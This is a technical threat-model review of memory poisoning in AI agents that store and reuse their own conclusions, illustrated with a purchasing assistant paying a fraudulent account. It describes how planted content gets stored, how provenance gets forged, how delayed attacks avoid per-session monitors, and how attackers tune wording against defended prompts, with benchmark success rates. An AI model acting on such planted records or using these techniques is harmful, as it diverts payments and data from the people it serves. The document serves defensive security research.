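# Threat model for AI systems that store and reuse their own conclusions: compromised sources, forged provenance and false corroboration

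## How a system that stores its conclusions works

A persistent reasoning system is an AI system that stores observations and conclusions and uses them as premises in later sessions. Most current examples are agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads material, reasons about it and calls tools such as a mail client or a payment service. An ordinary agent carries nothing over from one task to the next, but a persistent one keeps notes, so a false note it accepts in March can influence what it does in May. Security researchers call deliberately planting such notes memory poisoning. Companies already attempt it. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and written to make a user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

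*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, sets three conditions for such a system: the agent keeps its identity across sessions or restarts, it owns lasting state that it can change, and it can use that state in later actions. An agent that wakes only once a day can meet all three, but an agent that wipes its state between requests does not, even if it runs without pause.

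### What the system keeps

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which is stored and retrieved later. Long-term memory has three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds instructions that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds histories of the agent's own reasoning, which the agent can later reuse as premises.

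A purchasing assistant that a company uses to pay its suppliers might store a supplier's bank account number, the fact that last month's payment cleared, the steps for matching an invoice to an order, and a note on why it preferred one quotation to another. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the more damaging target, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does while a fact only informs it. In purchasing the difference is small, because an account number is a fact that determines where the money goes.

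### One claim, from message to payment

In March a supplier emails the assistant an invoice with a bank account number on it. The *source* of a claim is the person, page, tool, database or sensor it comes from, here the supplier. The *channel* is the route by which the claim reaches the system, here email. Different sources can easily share a channel, since anyone who can get mail into that inbox uses the same channel as the supplier.

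The assistant stores the number in an account record. A *record* is a stored claim together with whatever the system keeps about its origin, time and permitted use. The store also holds an approval record, which the assistant wrote when the purchasing manager told it that the company had approved this supplier. Some days later the assistant combines the two records into a rule to pay this supplier's invoices to that account. This payment rule is a *derived record*, one that the system wrote by summarising, combining or inferring from other records. The assistant also copies the number into a summary of supplier details. In May a new invoice arrives without bank details. The assistant finds the payment rule in its store and pays the invoice.

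These steps form a small graph with two *roots*, the supplier's message and the manager's instruction. A root is an original source item, where tracing a chain of derivation backwards ends. The system derived the account record from the message and the approval record from the instruction. It then derived the payment rule from both records and the supplier summary from the account record. Every payment follows from the payment rule. *Provenance* is the stored description of this graph, which shows where each record came from and which records the system derived it from. If the number in the message was false, the account record, the rule, the summary and the payments are all wrong, but the approval record is still sound.

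A system that keeps only the text of its records cannot make that separation. Ding and colleagues describe a full record as having eight fields: the content, the authority that lets it influence an action, the scope within which it applies, whether and how it may change, its provenance, a link to the decisions it influenced, its type (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment) and a time. They observe that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly.

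*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) shows with a small example why the other fields matter. An agent finds a stored instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may still be current, or someone may have superseded it since the last session. If the store omits source, time and validity, the model receives the same input in both cases, so it must act the same way in both and will be wrong in at least one. A more capable model does not help, because the missing information never reaches it. The agent could check the approval again, but storing the instruction was meant to save that work.

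### Writing, consolidation, retrieval and action

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memory, reduce the cycle to two operations. Let Mₜ be the content of the store after session t, xₜ the user's request in that session, and τₜ its transcript, which includes the request, the tool calls, everything the tools returned and the final answer. Then:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

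Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before the session's work begins, a retrieval procedure ρ selects the records cₜ that appear relevant to the request from the old store Mₜ₋₁, and the program adds them to the model's context. When the session ends, an update procedure U produces the new store from the old store and the transcript τₜ. U covers whatever a given product does to make this update, such as extracting facts, merging entries or linking them. The transcript includes a stranger's email as well as the user's own words, so U can draw on both when it produces the new store. Because session t reads Mₜ₋₁, whatever the system writes at the end of session t cannot affect its work until session t+1.

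Dash and colleagues find four occasions on which agents write to long-term memory. An explicit instruction may tell the agent to remember something. A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, may tell it to save whatever seems useful. The agent may compress its history when the session ends or the context window (the limited text a model can take in at once) fills up. It may also turn a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure. The model judges what to store in every case except the first, where the instruction specifies it. The standing policies are often loose. For example, the researchers cite the agent system OpenClaw, whose prompt asks for relevant or important information. Typically, whatever the agent decides to write is stored without a check. Researchers have paid comparatively little attention to such checks. Of the 435 works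 that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with validating a record before the agent relies on it. Ding and colleagues offer the corpus as a scoped map of the field, not a census.

As stores grow, systems consolidate them by condensing their contents. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), many practical agents keep no raw transcripts and store only compact, model-written notes. Condensing a claim can also change it. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a fresh one. Some of the stored notes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less, which indicates that the notes' wording had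 contributed to that reliance.

*Retrieval.* The system searches by similarity of meaning, keywords, links between entries, or a mixture of these. In May, a request to pay the supplier's invoice closely matches a rule about paying the supplier's invoices, so the system retrieves the rule. A close match doesn't show that a record is true or recent. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because it ranks higher in retrieval.

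*Action.* The model now plans using the retrieved records and may call a tool that moves money. The *action gate* is the check on whether a stored record may drive a consequential action like this. Lin and colleagues separate three decisions between retrieval and action, each of which needs its own evidence. The purchasing assistant would have to decide whether the rule still applies to this invoice, whether it conflicts with anything else retrieved (such as a different account number in another record), and whether someone with the authority has permitted this payment and its prerequisites are met. An assistant without a gate makes none of these decisions and pays because the search returned the rule.

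### What persistence changes

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email that misrepresents a user's preference so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an address the attacker chose. Without memory, the agent may leak one invoice, but with memory it may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in view. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after sending the email.

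An attack can therefore take effect long after it enters the system. *PerMIT* (2026) treats this delay as the defining risk of persistent memory and cites Trojan Hippo, an attack that enters through a single untrusted tool call and takes effect only in a later session. In the tests reported in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), attacks on undefended agents still worked with eight sessions in between, the longest gap tested. A supplier email in March and a payment in May would both look routine to a monitor that checks one session at a time, and nothing in either session would connect the two.

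By then the original text may also be gone. If the company's mail system has deleted the March message and the assistant has condensed its notes, only one sentence in the assistant's own words remains. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where stored entries came from, and agents treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge. The assistant then gives the payment rule the same weight as one the purchasing manager had dictated.

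One record can also lead to many others. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original poisoned entry keeps coming back, from propagation, in which later writes create new entries with the same content. After the May payment, for example, the assistant may log that it paid the invoice to that account, which creates a second record of the false number, now presented as a past success. How far the content spreads depends on how much material the system condenses at once. Lin and colleagues report a measurement by Ameur and colleagues, whose system LinEra treats everything in the model's context when it writes a note as a parent of that note. On ten long test conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B writing the notes, deleting 1% of the conversational turns removed 73.0% of the derived notes when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it processed four turns at a time.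 Those figures probably overstate real influence, since a turn can be in the context without shaping the note. Poisoned content can also spread beyond one user. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, describes a way to compromise the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, which has since been fixed. A single poisoned item could reach other sessions, other users and the subordinate agents that handle background tasks.

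### Neighbouring attacks

Memory poisoning is closely related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads during a task, and the model follows them. Within one session, prompt injection lasts only while the text is in the model's context, so the attacker has to get it there every time. Dash and colleagues stress that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. Attackers often use an injected instruction to get a false record stored, but a false record can also come from content without instructions, such as an invoice with a wrong account number, which a filter that looks for instructions would miss.

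Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples from which developers train a model, and so alters the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to any input. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares stored notes to a diary: the agent benefits from an entry only when it consults it, and the model's weights stay the same from one session to the next. A false record is therefore easier to inspect and delete than a false lesson in the weights, provided that someone can find the record and its copies. According to the paper, a passing injection becomes a lasting one when untrusted content can enter the store directly, which is a design choice and not a property of language models as such. The distinction between notes and weights is less clear in some newer designs. Lin and colleagues mention MemT-1.0, which leaves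 its learned parameters fixed but keeps its memories in a numerical matrix that each update modifies, so correcting a fact there means working out which updates produced it.

A third related attack is poisoning a document collection that a system searches afresh for each question, as in retrieval-augmented generation. Ding and colleagues distinguish such a system, which reads a collection that other people curate and rarely writes back to it, from a persistent agent, which fills its store from its own observations and actions. Suppose the purchasing assistant looked up the account number on the supplier's website before each payment. An intruder who altered the page for a day would divert only that day's payments, because the assistant would find the correct number again once the supplier restored the page. An assistant that had stored the altered number would keep paying the intruder. But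 fresh lookup exposes every payment to whatever the page contains at that moment, whereas an assistant that had stored the correct number earlier would have paid the supplier even while the page was altered.

### What a threat model must state

A threat model states what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what access the attacker has, and which components the owner takes on trust. In the purchasing assistant's case, the company wants to protect the destination of its payments. The attacker might be an outsider who wants money sent to his own account and whose only access is sending email to the address the assistant reads. The company trusts its store, the model, the action gate and the bank's payment service. These components form the *trusted base* of the defence, whose guarantee holds only if they behave correctly. The attacker's access varies most between threat models,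 from putting text on a web page to controlling the store itself.

Published studies specify these terms differently. In Dash and colleagues' work, the attacker can plant content in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs. He cannot read or edit the memory, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, and he does not know which model the agent runs on. Their work does not cover stores shared by several users. Yang and colleagues let their attacker add content only once, to the result of one tool call, and ordinary tasks then continue without interference.

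The two groups also define a successful attack differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it. Yang and colleagues measure storage separately and also measure whether the agent carries out the attacker's objective in a later session. A false account number that enters the store but never leads to a payment would count as a success under the first definition and a failure under the second, so an attack success rate means little without its definition.

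Lin and colleagues also ask evaluators to declare the boundary of the system, including any logs, summaries, indices, snapshots and copies that a claim covers. Otherwise, a company that deletes the account record and the payment rule, and tests only those two, could report that the false number is gone while the supplier summary still contains it and the assistant can still use it for a payment.

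## What the adversary can and cannot do

What an adversary can do to a persistent reasoning system depends on what he controls. He may be able to place content in an untrusted source (C1), control a trusted source (C2), forge provenance the system checks (C3), write to memory with a valid credential (C4), control every channel the system treats as independent evidence on a question (C5), or control the store, the action gate or the model (C6). C2 and C3 are easy to confuse because either can leave the purchasing assistant with a wrong account number under the supplier's name.

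### Authentic records and true ones

Suppose an intruder takes over the supplier's mailbox and emails a false account number from it. The assistant correctly records that the number came from the supplier's mailbox. The intruder has compromised a source, but the resulting record is *authentic*, meaning that its stated origin is correct. Now suppose an outsider sends the same number from his own address and gets the assistant to record it as coming from the supplier. The outsider has *forged* provenance, because the record's stated origin is false as well as the number.

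*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026), a formal study of when language-model agents may change a shared belief, makes the same distinction. It defines a forgery as an artefact that passes the validity check without having the required origin or authorisation, so a tool result that is authentic but false does not count as one.

Checks on origin can expose a forgery but not a false statement from a genuine source. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves this using two hypothetical worlds. In both, the same key signs the same message, byte for byte, but the message is true in one world and false in the other, perhaps because the signer made a mistake. A verifier that has only the signed statement receives identical input in both worlds, so it cannot be certain of the right answer in both. A stronger signature scheme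 would not help. Outside evidence, such as a bank's record of who holds an account, might help because it could differ between the two worlds.

A signature on a record also does not necessarily prove that the person quoted in it wrote the words. In Alpay and Alpay's design, an attester signs each record that enters an archive, including the field that names the person quoted, so the signature shows only that the attester vouched for the record. If the purchasing assistant signs a note about the supplier's account number, anyone can later verify that the assistant wrote the note, but the supplier may never have given that number.

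Nor can a system reliably recognise a forgery from its wording. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, study programs that decide what an agent may do from text alone, with nothing to mark who wrote which part. Let P_L be the distribution of everything the program reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record, and P_A the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the program then permits an action that uses the record's value, such as a payment to the account it names. They prove that

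p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a fake invoice has the format of a real one and a plausible account number, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote it, the distance is 0 and the program approves fake invoices exactly as often as real ones. Injected instructions are easier to catch because legitimate records rarely contain text addressed to the model.

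Information about origin therefore has to come from outside the text, and the model is a poor source of it. According to Dash and colleagues, one inherent limit of language models is that they cannot reliably tell which content came from which source once several sources share a context window.

### The six capabilities

Whether a source counts as trusted depends on what the system relies on it for. Ding and colleagues list seven kinds of principal and channel for a persistent agent. They usually trust the owner's instructions, but only within the scope the owner declared, and they trust the administrator on policy. They give partial trust to collaborators, external tool servers, the component that summarises memories and the agent's own reflections. They give none to web pages, files, emails and untrusted tool outputs. A tool may be reliable about the weather, for example, but still not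 be trusted to write a lasting instruction. Similarly, the company can believe what the supplier says about its own bank details without believing its claim that the company has approved it.

*C1: content in an untrusted source.* The adversary only has to get the assistant to read their text, which they can email to its inbox, publish on a web page or share in a document. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. An email claiming that the supplier has changed banks could work the same way. The paper distinguishes internal adversaries, such as employees, contractors and vendors, from external ones. Both can only send messages, but insiders' messages are more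 convincing because they know the names of colleagues and current projects.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the adversary imitate the user's wording, claim prior approval and spread paraphrases of one claim across many documents, long before the session he is targeting. C1 does not let him change what the real supplier sends or choose a record's origin label. If the system labels records correctly and checks the labels before it acts, it still treats his claim about the bank account as coming from an unknown sender.

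*C2: control of a trusted source.* An intruder could steal the password to the supplier's mailbox or alter the supplier's entry in a registry that the company consults. A dishonest employee of the supplier may not need to break in. The false number then arrives from the right place and passes every check of origin. Sometimes the attacker only needs to influence the source. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) classes the output of audited tools as only semi-trusted, because a tool can return authentic output that an attacker shaped through its input. For example, a tool could accurately extract bank details from an invoice that the attacker altered. Controlling the supplier does not let the attacker control what the purchasing manager or the bank says, or change records already in the store.

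The access an adversary needs to forge provenance (C3) depends on what the system checks. If the assistant takes the sender's name from the body of a message, anyone who can write the message can forge the name. If it verifies a digital signature, the adversary needs the signing key or a flaw in the software. Other systems label text by where it was loaded from. Fei and colleagues give the example of a project instruction file that the agent can edit and that the surrounding program loads as a user message in the next session. An adversary who gets the agent to add a line to that file can make the line appear to come from the user without breaking any cryptography.

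An outsider with C3 could make the purchasing assistant store his email as an approval from the manager. He could also forge a derivation link, so that the payment rule falsely appears to be based on a particular message. The manager would still deny the approval if asked, since C3 gives no control over what honest people say.

*C4: a valid credential to write memory.* The company might let several employees, or another department's agent, add records to the assistant's store. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes the attacker is a regular user with no special privileges, who writes to memory through ordinary queries and is limited only in how many they can send. If an employee recorded a false account number this way, the record would be authentic, because the employee did write it. The harm depends on how the store uses the writer's identity. Li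 and colleagues allow one user of a shared memory to be the adversary, but that user's statements have authority over that user alone. In a store that does not track writers, the employee's claim would carry as much weight as the manager's.

C4 does not include editing other people's records or choosing a different name to write under. Using a stolen account is a borderline case, since the credential is valid but the record names someone who didn't write it. A shared store can also cause harm without an adversary, and *PerMIT* cites work in which shared state contaminated users this way.

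*C5: total channel control.* An adversary has this capability relative to a particular question. Suppose the assistant accepts a new account number only if the supplier's email and web portal agree. An intruder who uses the supplier's mailbox to reset the portal password controls both, so he has C5 on this question although he began with one stolen password. He still cannot approve a different supplier on the manager's behalf. A phone call from the manager to the supplier could also expose him, because the call is not one of the assistant's channels. For many questions a system consults only one channel, so controlling that channel is enough for C5.

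*C6: control of the store, the gate or the model.* The adversary is inside the trusted base. He might have an administrator's password, work for the hosting company or have put malicious code in a software update. If he controlled the store, he could directly replace the number in the payment rule. If he controlled the gate, he could switch off the check on payments, and if he controlled the model, he could make it propose payments that no record supports.

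Some designs tolerate part of this. Alpay and Alpay assume that the memory service, the retrieval service and the model may be hostile, but trust the keys, the gate and a verifier that keeps an authentic checkpoint of the log. A hostile store could then withhold a signed record but not alter one undetected. Even full C6 does not extend beyond the company's system, so the adversary cannot reach the bank's own payment limits or the supplier's copy of its March email.

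### How the capabilities combine

The numbers do not rank the capabilities, and an adversary who has one may lack those before it. The intruder in the supplier's mailbox may have no account on the company's system, and the employee with an account may control no outside source. An engineer who controls the store but not the keys can delete a signed approval but cannot produce one. If the assistant labels every writer correctly, C2 over a single supplier may cost the company more than C4, because the assistant has reason to believe the supplier about bank details and little reason to believe an arbitrary employee.

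Adversaries gain by combining capabilities. The payment rule in the purchasing example relies on an account record and an approval record, so an outsider could supply the account number by email (C1) and forge the manager's label on the approval (C3). If the assistant launders a stranger's email, by rewriting it as its own note and losing the origin label, C1 gives the adversary much of what he would otherwise need C3 to obtain.

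### Replay, omission and delay

An adversary can also mislead the assistant without making a false statement or forging a label. In a *replay*, he resends a genuine message unchanged, outside the time or context it was meant for. In an *omission*, he withholds a genuine message, and in a *delay*, he holds it back temporarily.

Suppose the purchasing manager approves the supplier in March and cancels the approval in April. An adversary who controls the mail server could drop the cancellation. An adversary who can write to the file where the assistant keeps the manager's messages could insert the March approval again after the cancellation, so that it looks like the latest decision. Fei and colleagues include both attacks in their threat model, along with splicing and reordering records. Authenticating each message separately does not detect the missing cancellation, because there is no message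 to check, or the repeated approval, because that message is authentic. Their design therefore also authenticates the complete, ordered list of the user's messages, and permits no action if anything is missing or out of place.

Alqithami limits replay with a freshness window. The system accepts evidence issued at time r only at times t for which

0 ≤ t − r ≤ Δ

With Δ set to 30 days, an approval issued on 1 March stops working after 31 March if the adversary cannot change its timestamp. Until then, he can replay it repeatedly unless the system also records which approvals it has used. The company would also have to reconfirm facts that stay true for years, such as every supplier's account number, each month.

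An adversary can cause an omission before there is any message to withhold. Alqithami points out that an adversary's messages can influence which searches an agent runs and what inputs it gives its tools, and so change which authentic results exist. Keeping only the results that support one side has a similar effect. Authenticating the results does not show that the search was balanced. For example, if someone steers the assistant towards the one page that shows a new account number, everything it collects is genuine, but it never sees the old number.

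Alqithami defines two further adversaries. The first controls several agents or validators and coordinates their actions, including what evidence they select and what they attest. The second is deliberately weak and can send no valid evidence that the system has not already seen. Suppose the system starts with no valid evidence, generates none, and has a trusted component that lets only valid evidence change its leading hypothesis. Alqithami proves that the weak adversary can then never change that hypothesis, however persuasive or numerous the messages it sends. The restriction on this adversary rules out more than forgery, since it also prevents the adversary from sending a genuinely signed false statement that the system has not seen. The proof therefore covers persuasion without evidence but not a compromised source.

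### What the adversary wants

The adversary's most modest goal is a *false belief*, such as a wrong account number in the store, which does no harm until the assistant uses it. A more ambitious goal is a *biased answer*, such as recommending the adversary's firm when the manager asks which supplier is most reliable. A *consequential action*, such as a payment, changes something outside the conversation.

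Defences differ in which of these they try to prevent. The guarantee in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* covers consequential actions, but an answer may still draw on untrusted memory if it shows where the memory came from. Li and colleagues count an answer as a successful attack if it treats a memory as a preference, decision or permission that no entitled person expressed, but not if it only reports what a document said. An assistant that presented the adversary's recommendation as the company's preference would therefore fail by their standard but could still satisfy the guarantee about actions.

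In *data theft*, the adversary uses the assistant to send information out. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, takes this as the adversary's goal and lists three preconditions: a store that fills automatically from conversations, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that can transmit data. A purchasing assistant that reads and sends email meets all three. Torres and colleagues distinguish between getting the agent to disclose private information and planting instructions that make it covertly report on the user's activities. They also list scope escalation, in which the agent takes actions beyond its intended role.

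Their list of goals and the attack classes in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* omit suppressing a true claim and discrediting an honest source. Some safeguards make both easier. If the company used the design by Fei and colleagues, a competitor who wanted the supplier to go unpaid could remove one of the manager's messages instead of planting an account number. The gate would then permit nothing, which would protect the company's money but leave the supplier unpaid.

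When the claims with the highest authority conflict, *SAFE-Mem* marks them all as contested and the agent reports the disagreement. This has a similar side effect, because an adversary who can make a claim with the same authority as the supplier's can get a true account number marked as contested. If the adversary does this often enough, the company may stop relying on the supplier altogether.

### What published threat models assume

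The six works compared here all propose defences, but they give the adversary different access.

| Work | Who may write false content | Who sets origin labels | Can the adversary compromise a trusted tool? | Can he fake the user's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* | Authors of documents, web pages, tool outputs and other users' messages | A monitor, from the channel | Assumed not; the monitor would label a compromised tool's output as trusted | No; the approval channel is out of reach |
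| *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* | Anyone who controls what the agent observes from outside | The platform | He can feed it external data, but its output then inherits the low trust of that data | Fake markers in text fail; deceiving the real user is out of scope |
| Li and colleagues | Authors of pages, emails, documents and tool outputs, or another user of a shared memory | The agent's runtime, from the channel | Tool outputs count as untrusted from the start | Text may claim approval, but the user's own messages are out of reach |
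| Ouyang and Hou | Authors of pages and documents, controllers of external tools, and other agents with permission to write | The host, which also holds the writers' signing keys | He can influence authentic output | Not without the user's key |
| Fei and colleagues | Authors of data the agent reads, with access to some files that the surrounding program reads back | The surrounding program, when text arrives | He can supply text that a trusted tool returns, which the design leaves unauthenticated | No, but text the user pastes counts as the user's |
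| Alpay and Alpay | Outside writers, the memory service, the retrieval service and the model | An attester with its own key | Retrieval may be hostile; the gate and verifier may not | Not without the owner's key; coerced approval is out of scope |

All six put the labelling of records, or the keys that protect the labels, beyond the adversary's control. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* acknowledges that forged or mistaken platform labels would break its protection. Studies that mainly demonstrate attacks also exclude C6. Torres and colleagues assume that the user account is secure and that the store resists outside tampering. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), on memories that redirect an agent's choice of actions, treats the tools, the system prompt and the execution environment as trusted. It argues that even a separate, protected channel for system policies leaves a gap, because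 attacker-written content can enter the user's channel and influence a later plan.

Ouyang and Hou assume the adversary has full knowledge of their defence, but in their main tests the attack inputs were fixed in advance. Those results do not show how the defence would perform against an adversary who probed it and adjusted the attack.

All six designs rule out the crudest approval fraud, an email that merely claims the manager said yes. An adversary would need C3 or C6 to forge the approval event itself. Deceiving the real manager into approving requires neither, and the resulting approval is authentic. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* leaves such deception to user authentication and the design of confirmation screens, and Alpay and Alpay exclude psychological manipulation of the owner from their guarantees. This may take little deception. For example, a manager who copies the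 bank details from a fraudulent invoice into an instruction to the assistant gives them the manager's own authority.

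## Planting false content through a source, and screening for it

An outsider with C1 can email the purchasing assistant a false account number at almost no cost, but the email alone moves no money. The assistant must store the number, retrieve it when the next invoice arrives, and then pay the account it names. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study a delayed attack of this kind, which they call sleeper memory poisoning. A false memory about the user lies unused in the store until a later conversation brings it up. They measure each stage separately, and the three rates multiply:

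P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor counts only false records that reached the store, and the third only those that reached the model's context. The attack succeeds only if all three stages work, so a defender can stop it at any one of them.

The same text has to survive all three stages, and wording that helps at one can hurt at another. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for four published attacks on four open-source memory systems. Rewording the hostile text to match likely future requests cut the share that the systems stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. The systems also rewrote what they stored. Retrieval succeeded in 93.1% of cases when the researchers put the original text directly into the store,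 but in 77.9% after a memory system had rewritten it.

### Getting the false record stored

Dash and colleagues break down the writing stage in detail. Their benchmark, MPBench, presented at a workshop of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, contains 3,240 attack cases across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and file operations. Each case hides one piece of hostile content in material the agent reads. After the session, a language model judge checks the store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then open a new session, ask a related question and check whether the agent's response reflects the instruction. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

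They trace the attacks to nine weaknesses: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the agent's architecture. One of them gives an outsider some control over when the agent condenses its history, because sending long content can fill the context window and trigger condensing while the hostile text is still in view. HERMES also revises its stored procedures after each use and treats every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step that causes no error therefore becomes more firmly embedded each time the agent uses the procedure.

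The benchmark covers six classes of attack. In the table, "stored" is the share of cases where the false record entered memory, and "then used" is the share of stored records that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | How the record gets in | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Outside text tells the agent to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
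| Conditional command | The instruction takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition | A claim recurs across inputs, so the model keeps it when condensing | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible fact | A false statement fits the agent's policy on what to save | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | An invented past success imitates the agent's own experience records | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
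| Poisoned procedure | A task leads the agent to save a procedure with a harmful step | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The paper's headline attack success rate of 50.46% is the average of the two systems' storage rates and does not count harmful actions. The agent both stored the record and later let it shape a response in about 5% of all cases for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. These figures come from multiplying the storage rate by the rate at which stored records shaped a response within each class, then averaging over classes.

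Two design choices account for much of the gap. HERMES saves more freely and condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's memory enters the context only when the agent calls a search tool. These choices also help an agent on long tasks, so tightening them makes the agent somewhat less useful. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison because the researchers used a single model and, in the email, Slack and web cases, gave the agent the hostile text directly, labeled as untrusted external data, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

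How often planted content is stored also depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. The false memory concerned matters such as the user's preferences or beliefs in 500 pairs, and actions the agent should take in the other 200. One language model proposed templates and another criticised the failures, to find wording that worked across many documents. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For actions, the rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.

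A cruder attack placed the false memory inside an invented user review. In this set-up, it succeeded less than 5% of the time against the two GPT models and never against Claude, but it worked for 79.0% of the preferences against DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker would therefore need to search for better wording against the GPT models and Claude, but would hardly need to against DeepSeek.

Assistants built on all six models stored fewer false preferences when a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to save. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a set-up that imitated OpenAI's product, but less in set-ups that imitated Anthropic's or Google's. An owner therefore cannot judge a product's risk from its model's score alone.

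The simplest defence at this stage is an instruction in the system prompt not to form memories from outside content. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's storage rate for false preferences from 88.6% to zero, but GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6%. Instructions refined by an automatic prompt optimiser brought every model to 6.2% or below. The researchers then repeated their search for attack wording with access to the defended prompt, and Kimi K2.6's storage rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Another defence wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted. With these markers, GPT-5.5 stored 4.6% of the false preferences but GPT-5.4 stored 69.6%, so the owner of an assistant would have to retest this defence after changing models.

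### From the store to an action

Because retrieval is selective, a false record mostly affects requests close to its subject. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate model selected which memories to show the assistant. It picked the false memory for 90% to 98% of later requests on a related topic and for 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. This limit matters little to an attacker who wants supplier payments, because a request to pay the supplier is closely related to the false record.

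Once a related false memory about an action was in context, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 60%, but it stored only 6.5% of such memories, so it resisted the attack mostly at the writing stage. It would often act on a false record that reached the store by another route, such as a colleague's account or an earlier model that accepted false content more readily. With all three stages combined, attacks on related requests succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, depending on the model.

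Yang and colleagues tracked planted content for longer and compared memory systems as well as models. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, contains 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with up to 60 sessions per sequence. Most of the tests used GPT-5.6 Luna. In sequences that stayed within one of these fields, four of the five memory systems stored some form of the hostile instruction in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, did so in 60.75% of runs.

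A-MEM, which searches notes on past sessions, then retrieved the instruction in 89.84% of later tasks, while Graphiti retrieved it in only 33.43%. In one banking run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned short statements about relationships that left the instruction out. Even when the instruction was retrieved, the agent carried out the attacker's objective in about a quarter of those tasks or fewer, or between 7.76% and 21.02% of all later tasks.

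These figures come from untuned text. The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise the text against each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. In A-MEM, the share of runs in which the attacker succeeded at least once rose from 45.70% to 70.97%. A-MEM stored and retrieved the text about as often as before, but the agent followed it about twice as often. Evidence that an agent rarely follows fixed text therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can practise on a copy of the same system.

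An attack is harder when the store already holds many genuine records. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the tasks began, and every system then retrieved the poison less often. The agent never carried out the attacker's objective in a later task with Letta, and did so in 5.32% of later tasks with Memora. However, 45.16% of the Memora runs included at least one such task, and this figure matters more to an attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment.

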